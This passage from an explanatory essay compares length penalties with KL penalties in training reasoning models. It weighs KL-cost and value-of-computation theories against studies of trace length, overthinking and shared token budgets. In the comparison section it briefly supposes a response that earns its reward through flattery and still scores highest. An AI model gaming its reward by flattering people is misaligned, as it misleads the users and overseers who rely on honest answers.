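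Developers also choose the weight of the length penalty, just as they choose β. Arora and Zanette tried four positive values. Aggarwal and Welleck fixed theirs at 0.0003 without much tuning. In *LEASH*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) say that fixed penalties on length are hard to tune and don't adapt as a model's reasoning changes during training. They treat length as a constraint and adjust the penalty by a Lagrangian method, much as Ziegler and colleagues' controller adjusts β. The developer then chooses a target length instead of a penalty weight.

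A model can learn to write shorter traces without learning to solve problems in fewer tokens. Arora and Zanette also tried fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model directly on the shortest of its correct answers. Its traces on AIME shrank from 13,173 tokens to 5,604, and its accuracy fell from 55.7% to 20%. Shorter traces also contain less checking. In L1's answers of about 4,000 tokens, words associated with verification and self-correction were about twice as frequent as in answers of 512 tokens.

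Some of the savings are real gains in efficiency. In Arora and Zanette's tests, the original DeepSeek model wrote more than a page when asked how much 1 + 1 is, with detours through set theory, Roman numerals and Euclid. After training at α = 0.4, it answered in a few lines. L1-Max averaged 46.2% on four mathematics tests with about 720 tokens per answer, while the ordinary chat model it was developed from got 41.0% with about 750. Training can therefore put some of the work into the weights, as amortization does for search. Token counts alone can't distinguish this from skipped checks or from the trick that Graves's networks learned, so accuracy on hard questions is a better test.

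### Comparison with the KL penalty

Length penalties and KL penalties have the same form, expected reward minus a weighted penalty. In both, the right weight depends on the scale of the reward, and a network may fail to reach the optimum. Arora and Zanette prove that their objective preserves perfect accuracy, but only for a model that can represent any distribution over answers. The reward-tilted reference relies on the same assumption.

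A KL penalty and a length penalty often appear in the same training run. Chen and colleagues, for example, put a KL term in the same objective as their rule for length. Arora and Zanette kept the KL coefficient at 0.001 in every experiment, but the average response length on MATH500 ranged from 1,719 to 3,340 tokens as they varied α, the strength of the length penalty. So fixing the KL coefficient left the amount of computation largely undetermined. They didn't test the reverse, holding α fixed and varying the KL coefficient.

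The KL penalty on a language model's replies includes a tiny penalty on length, somewhat like PonderNet's penalty on computation, because the length of a reply is part of the output. If the reference stops after any given token with probability 1/1,000, continuing adds about 0.001 nats per token, which at β = 0.001 reduces the reward by a millionth of a unit. L1's coefficient is 300 times larger. The rest of the divergence depends on which tokens the model writes.

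Another difference is that the KL penalty is zero for an exact copy of the reference, while a fixed penalty per token is zero only when the model writes nothing. A length penalty therefore offers none of the protection sought under the mild-optimization reading. If responses A, B and C from the earlier example are equally long, the length penalty lowers their scores by the same amount, and C still scores highest even if it earned its reward by flattery.

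The length penalty γ can also be set from the actual cost of computation, as Graves hoped. If a correct answer is worth 10 cents and a thousand tokens cost 1 cent to generate, γ should be 0.0001, the value in the middle row of the earlier table. Cheaper hardware would lower γ and lengthen the best trace by a calculable amount. Nobody has a comparable way to work out β from the price of hardware, since a nat of divergence can require one draw, thousands of draws, or no extra computation at all.

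## Whether bounded-rationality models predict how AI systems economize computation

Reasoning models are a good test for a theory of limited computation because the length of their traces varies from problem to problem and is easy to measure in tokens. The theory with the KL term and its main rival both have implications for when traces should be long. Since late 2025, researchers have compared traces with human thinking times, the size of the task, and the best possible use of a fixed budget.

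### Forecasts from the KL cost

If divergence measures deliberation, effort should rise with the distance between the answer a system would give immediately and the one it gives after thinking. Let p be the chance that the immediate answer is right and a the chance after deliberation. Sorting answers only into right and wrong, the divergence is

KL = a · log(a/p) + (1 − a) · log[(1 − a)/(1 − p)]

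Suppose deliberation raises a model's accuracy to 95% on two questions, and its immediate answers are right 50% of the time on one and 1% on the other. The KL divergences of the deliberated answers from the immediate ones are 0.49 and 4.18 nats. If the number of tokens is proportional to the divergence, the second question should take about 8 times as many. If it grows exponentially with the divergence, as it does for some searches, the second question should take about 40 times as many. A question that the model already answers reliably should take almost no deliberation.

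The theory also implies diminishing returns. Suppose the immediate answer is right one time in a thousand. The first 25 percentage points of accuracy take 1.2 nats of divergence, the next 1.6, the next 1.9 and the last 2.3. If divergence is the logarithm of search effort, each doubling of effort adds 0.69 nats, so each doubling should raise accuracy by a similar but slowly shrinking amount. When whole answers are drawn blindly, accuracy instead grows in proportion to effort, since it takes at least 250 draws on average to be right 25% of the time and 500 to be right 50% of the time.

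Bounded-rationality models predict that deliberation increases smoothly with the stakes. When the tilt is weak, the divergence is about σ²/(2β²) nats, so doubling every reward should roughly quadruple it. In the three-response example, doubling the rewards at β = 1 raises the divergence from 0.25 to 1.11 nats. Doubling them again raises it only to 2.54 nats, because the policy is becoming nearly deterministic.

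The theory's search procedures also lead to different predictions about how the length of an attempt relates to its correctness when a system tries the same problem repeatedly. A rejection sampler accepts or rejects each draw independently, so the number of draws does not depend on which answer it accepts. Right and wrong answers should therefore take equally long on average. An agent that keeps its best candidate until it is interrupted should do better the longer it runs, so its right answers should come from longer attempts on average than its wrong ones.

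### Forecasts from the value of computation

The rival account, resource-rational analysis, asks whether each further step of thinking is worth its cost. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes it as a way of modelling cognition that treats bounded rationality as optimality under constraints. Lieder and Griffiths (2020) developed it as an account of human thought, and its central quantity goes back to Russell and Wefald (1991). Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, gives a one-step version:

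mVOC(s) = E[V(s′) − V(s)] − κ

Here s is the agent's current state of deliberation, and s′ is its state after one more unit of computation. V is the expected utility of stopping and giving the best available answer, and κ is the utility lost by performing that unit. The agent should keep computing while mVOC, the marginal value of computation, is positive.

Suppose an agent's answer has a 60% chance of being right, and spending 1 cent on another thousand tokens would raise this to 65%. If a right answer is worth 10 cents, the improvement is worth half a cent and the agent should stop. If a right answer is worth a dollar, the improvement is worth 5 cents and the agent should continue. Considering only the next step can make the agent stop too early, because a step that achieves nothing alone may be necessary for a later one that solves the problem.

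Deciding whether to continue by estimating the gain from the next step is the kind of meta-reasoning that Ortega and colleagues rejected because it leads to a regress. Their objection has some force, since the estimate also takes computation. But training may supply the estimate with little computation, as a habit of stopping in certain situations.

Both theories forecast more effort on harder problems, but they disagree in other cases.

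| Change | KL cost | Value of computation |
|---|---|---|
| The immediate answer is already reliable | Almost no deliberation | Almost no deliberation |
| Checking takes more steps, but the immediate and final answers stay the same | No change | More deliberation |
| The stakes double | Divergence about four times larger, if small | Length doubles, if accuracy rises with the logarithm of length |
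| The price of a token rises | Gradual return to the immediate answer | Deliberation can stop abruptly |
| Several problems share a budget | Equal reward for the last nat spent on each | Equal gain from the last token spent on each |

The abrupt stop occurs when early tokens are useless by themselves. If using 5,000 tokens gives a 90% chance of solving a problem, and stopping sooner earns no reward, the problem is worth attempting as long as the penalty per token is at most 0.00018 of the reward. Just above that penalty, the best length falls from 5,000 tokens to zero.

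The value of computation takes as given how accuracy rises with length, which makes it harder to refute. The KL theory makes a more definite prediction about that curve, and it agrees with the one result reported earlier, in which L1's accuracy rose by about the same amount with each doubling of length. But that result comes from a single 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, and many curves that level off look similar over a few doublings.

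### Traces and human thinking times

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) gave people and reasoning models the same problems. Their preprint, *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, covered four kinds of reasoning, and the published version covered seven. In MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, de Varda explains that the team counted tokens instead of processing time because processing time depends more on the hardware than on the model's effort. Arithmetic took the least effort for both people and models, and visual puzzles with colored grids took the most.

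The correlation between the length of DeepSeek-R1's traces and human response times averaged 0.57 within a single kind of problem. Across the seven kinds it was 0.97, though this rests on only seven points. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) found a similar match on tasks that required inferring the best explanation of some facts. The match improved when the models explored several lines of reasoning.

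These results confirm that harder problems get longer traces, as both theories predict. They can't distinguish between the theories, because de Varda and colleagues didn't measure the models' immediate answers or the benefit of each additional token.

The match could also be superficial. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) tested this with finer comparisons. It ran OpenAI's open models GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B on six of the seven tasks and compared arithmetic problems that differed in one respect, such as the number of digits. The harder version got the longer trace in 47 of 48 comparisons. Some of these results are unsurprising, since adding three numbers takes more writing than adding two. Carrying is a better test because 27 + 48 and 21 + 48 are equally long to write down. Carrying reliably slowed people down when the problems were in digits but not in words, and GPT-OSS-120B's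 traces showed the same difference.

### Overthinking

Vankov and colleagues (2026) objected that models also write long traces for trivial questions such as 2 + 2, which suggests they have learned to be verbose. Hu and Wang reply that this is probably because traces have a minimum length. Models could have such a minimum and still economize on computation above it, but both theories predict almost no deliberation when the immediate answer is reliable.

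Training may explain the discrepancy. Developers often reward reasoning models for correct answers without penalizing token use, which makes κ effectively zero. Such a model should keep computing whenever more computation has even a tiny expected benefit. Value-of-computation theory can therefore explain overthinking if κ reflects the training objective rather than the operator's electricity bill. Setting β close to zero in the KL theory wouldn't explain a long trace for 2 + 2, because the answer doesn't change.

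In some cases, models also do better with less thinking. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) compared one attempt with full thinking against several attempts without it, on two benchmarks where a program checks proofs. On MiniF2F, skipping the thinking raised accuracy from 34.8% to 36.4% and cut total tokens from about 744,000 to 190,000. On ProofNet, it raised accuracy from 5.5% to 6.9% with about a quarter of the tokens. Multiple attempts help here because the checker picks out any successful one, so the result doesn't apply to questions without a checker.

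### Changing method as the task grows

An agent that economizes should also choose methods that need less computation. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026) tested four models on a puzzle in which two of N variables determine an outcome by a known logical rule, such as AND. The model sees the results of T trials and has to identify the pair. It can test the candidate pairs one by one, or go through the trials and eliminate pairs that don't fit. The second method requires keeping track of all the remaining pairs.

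The 3,000 puzzles had between 3 and 16 variables. Another language model classified the method in each response and agreed with human labels on 86 of 100 test cases. With three variables, the models mostly tested pairs one by one, and as the number of variables grew they switched to elimination. More trials shifted them slightly back towards testing pairs. For XOR rules, where the outcome depends on whether the two variables differ, the Qwen models hardly used elimination.

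Hu and colleagues conclude that resource rationality emerges from longer reasoning without an explicit penalty on computation. The AI models adapted their method to the task, but the evidence that they calculated how much computation each method would take is weaker. The best statistical model, which used the number of pairs and the number of trials, had a pseudo-R² of only 0.16. Hu and colleagues fitted no cost function, and the AI models could have learned from human examples which method suits each puzzle size.

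The trace lengths are more informative about the KL theory. Models that had to answer directly soon fell to about chance as N grew, while the reasoning models were almost always right. The divergence between the immediate and final answers is therefore about the logarithm of the number of pairs, N(N − 1)/2, which is 3.3 nats for 8 variables and 4.8 nats for 16, however many trials the model sees. But response length rose linearly with the number of trials as well as with N. Puzzles with the same divergence took different amounts of computation, which counts against the KL theory and fits the value of computation.

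XOR rules also took more text than the others, even though the number of pairs was the same. With random inputs, an XOR trial rules out about half of the wrong pairs, more than the average of about three eighths or fewer for an AND trial. But the information from an XOR trial is harder to use because it eliminates only combinations of variables, while an AND trial with a positive outcome eliminates every variable that was off. The amount of computation here depends on how easily a method can use the information, which a KL divergence over answers doesn't measure.

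### When to give up

Long reasoning traces on hard problems could come from useful persistence or from a failure to stop. Wang compares successful and failed attempts at the same problem to separate sensitivity to difficulty from how further work is allocated. The data cover six reasoning models and come from de Varda and colleagues and earlier human studies.

On visual puzzles, with 400 items and 4,091 human attempts, the models' traces again tended to be longer where people took longer (correlations of 0.16 to 0.30). But successful human attempts lasted about 27% longer than failed attempts at the same puzzle, while successful model traces were about 21% shorter than failed ones. The pattern was similar on 144 questions about everyday physical and social situations, although the human difference wasn't statistically significant. On a third task, relational reasoning, Wang analysed people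 and models separately and found that successful attempts were longer for both. A joint analysis still found a difference between people and models, but each model made only five to eight errors.

Some people gave up quickly. Among failed human attempts at the visual puzzles, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the grid and the slowest quarter had 79. Failed model traces contained more hedging words such as "wait" and "actually" than successful traces of the same length, and on the relational task they were also more repetitive.

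Neither result fits the rejection sampler, which should take equally long whether it succeeds or fails. The human pattern fits an interrupted search better, because longer searches have more chance of success. The models' pattern contradicts both accounts. The value of computation can explain why people quit when progress seems unlikely, and Wang suggests that models continue because their training makes further search look promising or rewards features of long answers. This explanation is plausible, but the theory is so flexible that almost any stopping pattern is rational for some set of expectations and some κ.

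Each model tried each item only once, so the successful and failed traces being compared on an item come from different models. Repeated attempts by one model could give a different result. Wang proposes randomly assigning token budgets to runs of the same model on the same item, then measuring how the chance of a correct answer changes. If accuracy rose with the budget, persistence would be worthwhile on average even though many long attempts fail.

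### Problems that share a budget

A shared budget makes the trade-off in computation explicit, because a token used on one problem is unavailable to the others. In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models sets of six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning, with three easy, two medium and one hard problem in each set. The budget was either 20% or 80% of what the same model used without a limit, measured in output tokens when the model worked without tools and in actions when it had them.

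They also ran each problem alone at several budget levels, five times at each, and calculated the split of the shared budget that would have produced the most correct answers. For six leading models, this "oracle" split beat the model's own allocation in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other. Without tools, the average gap was 1.16 correct answers out of six. The shortfall therefore comes at least partly from how the models divide the budget.

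The oracle somewhat overstates the gap because it chooses budget levels using the same noisy runs that determine its score, so lucky runs raise that score. A problem that a model solves 20% of the time will show a success rate of at least 40% in about a quarter of five-run samples. The order effect is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the oracle. Both theories predict that order won't matter, but without tools, every model was less accurate on the sixth problem than on the first at both budgets, even though the order was random. At the tighter budget, the first problem took between 20.5% and 52.9% of the output, compared with 16.7% under an equal split.

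At the looser budget without tools, an equal split also beat the models' own allocation for three of the six models according to the paper's abstract, but for four according to its results section. At the tighter budget, an equal split can be useless. For example, it would have given GPT-5.5 6 tokens for each abstract reasoning problem.

Models with tools can use test results to change their plans. Wang, Ma and colleagues examined how often the models made a "resource-rational" update, meaning a change of strategy that responds to new evidence and the remaining budget. Five of the six models did substantive work on more than half of the problems, but only DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed the 50% reference line for such updates. That line is descriptive and doesn't follow from either theory. GPT-5.5 and Tencent's Hy-3 made no substantive strategy changes by the study's definition, although GPT-5.5 had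 some of the best scores with tools.

With the tighter budget, most models missed solvable problems mainly because they had used up the budget on others. With the looser budget, most gave up on problems after making partial progress. This second failure is the opposite of the persistence Wang found on single problems, so these models don't have a general tendency to think too long.

Requiring the models to try every problem briefly before going deeper helped in some cases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's programming score rose from 2.60 to 4.10, but Hy-3's abstract reasoning score fell from 1.22 to 0.48. Wang, Ma and colleagues attribute the gains in programming to compilers and tests, which show early on where more work will help. This is consistent with the value of computation, which implies that an agent can allocate effort well only if it can estimate the gain.

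General ability didn't predict good allocation. Shortfalls from the oracle differed by 9.6 to 21.0 percentage points between models within 3 points of each other on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than fifty benchmarks, and by 12.0 to 19.2 between models more than 4 points apart. With only six models, the comparison could have missed a moderate relationship.

### Effort settings in deployed systems

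Companies now let users choose how much a model reasons. According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning models accept an effort level from none to max, and Google's Gemini has a thinking level whose lowest setting minimizes delay and cost. GPT-5 sends each request to a fast model or a slower reasoning model, depending on the request's complexity. Open models offer similar settings and often default to the highest. *Reasoning Tokens and Thinking Budgets* (Laurent, 2026) reports that Anthropic is replacing fixed token budgets with an effort setting on its newest models, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek all bill reasoning tokens at the same rate as visible output.

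The provider therefore sets the levels and the default, the customer picks a level, and training determines how the model spreads tokens over individual problems. Normally only the customer knows what a right answer is worth and pays for the tokens, so the comparison of value and cost happens largely outside the model.

The effect of a reasoning setting on cost varies widely. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* tested models on choices, including some where one option was the default. On those, GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much at its low setting as at its minimal setting, and more than 100 times as much at medium. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about three times as much with a default as without one, possibly because it reasoned about the default as well as the options. A theory in which a default answer saves deliberation would not predict this increase.

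Hu and Wang, by contrast, found that GPT-OSS wrote traces of almost the same length for arithmetic at low, medium and high effort, and that lengths varied only modestly on harder tasks. The correlation with human times across tasks was 0.89 at all three levels. They conclude that the setting caps trace length and that the model learned during training how to distribute effort, which is a form of amortization. Because the setting barely changed the amount of computation, the experiment gives little evidence about what a real change would do.

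Prompt instructions don't reliably control how many tokens a model uses either. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 often ignored a token budget stated in the prompt. Training a model with a reward for staying within 100 tokens of the target made it follow budgets better.

None of these studies varied the stakes while holding the problem fixed, so they did not test the predictions about stakes. An experiment could test them by offering the same question for 1 point and for 10, deducting a stated amount per token, and checking whether trace length changes.

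### Fitting a KL cost to a model's computation

*Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* fitted people's choices using models that penalize policy complexity, which is the mutual information between situations and actions. These models generally described the choices better than standard reinforcement learning models did. Older evidence on response times also supports the information-theoretic theory. In Hick's experiments, response times rose roughly linearly with the information needed to choose a response, so going from two equally likely options to four added about as much time as going from four to eight.

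*Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* predicts that shorter deadlines will produce simpler policies, lower rewards and more frequent use of a safe default action. For language models, a token limit could serve as the deadline.

*Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applied the idea to artificial agents in two small grid worlds. A larger penalty made policies simpler and reaction times shorter, except in places where the agent had to move precisely. But the model derives these reaction times from the information cost, so the result illustrates the theory without measuring how much arithmetic the agents performed.

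No published study seems to have fitted a KL cost to the computation of a language model. *Reasoning as Compression* (2026) puts an information cost on the reasoning trace, but as a training objective. The closest measurement is in *Multiple Token Divergence* (Herrmann, Alcaide and colleagues, 2025). Some language models have a small extra module that predicts upcoming tokens without running the full network, and the paper measures effort as the KL divergence between the full network's prediction and the module's. This closely resembles the theory, with the module's quick guess as the answer before deliberation and the full network's prediction as the answer after it.

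On a set of mathematics problems graded from 1 to 5, the average divergence per token correlated with difficulty at 0.18 for the 7-billion-parameter model MiMo. This correlation is statistically reliable but accounts for only about 3% of the variation. When a correct solution was paired with an incorrect one, the correct solution had the lower divergence 67% of the time.

However, the full network does the same amount of arithmetic for every token, whether or not it changes the module's guess. Herrmann and colleagues also give an example in which the divergence greatly overstates the work. If a text is either random tokens or one token repeated, one bit of information distinguishes the cases. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that one bit can change the prediction by almost 16 bits. They reduce the problem by letting the module see the latest token. The measure is then a useful indication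 of how much the deeper layers contribute to a prediction, but not of how much computation the model chose to use.

A proper test would start with the probabilities a model gives to each possible answer without a reasoning trace. For multiple-choice questions, researchers can read these from the network's output. They would then let the model reason freely many times, group the traces by final answer, and compute the divergence between the answer distributions with and without reasoning. They would also need runs with randomly assigned computation budgets, as Wang proposes, to measure what extra computation achieves.

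A measure of computation would have to include discarded attempts and tool calls as well as tokens. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) models the energy used by a reply as the energy for reading the prompt, spread over all the output tokens, plus the energy for generating each token. Token counts are therefore a reasonable measure for one model and one prompt, but comparisons between models or between long and short prompts should use energy.

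The fit would have to use a single β for all questions, predict trace lengths on questions left out of the fit, and change as expected when the reward or the price per token changes. The most useful questions would have equally unreliable immediate answers and equally reliable final answers but require different amounts of work, such as puzzles with the same number of variables but different numbers of trials to check. For these puzzles, a KL cost predicts equal effort, while the value of computation predicts longer traces when there are more trials to check.
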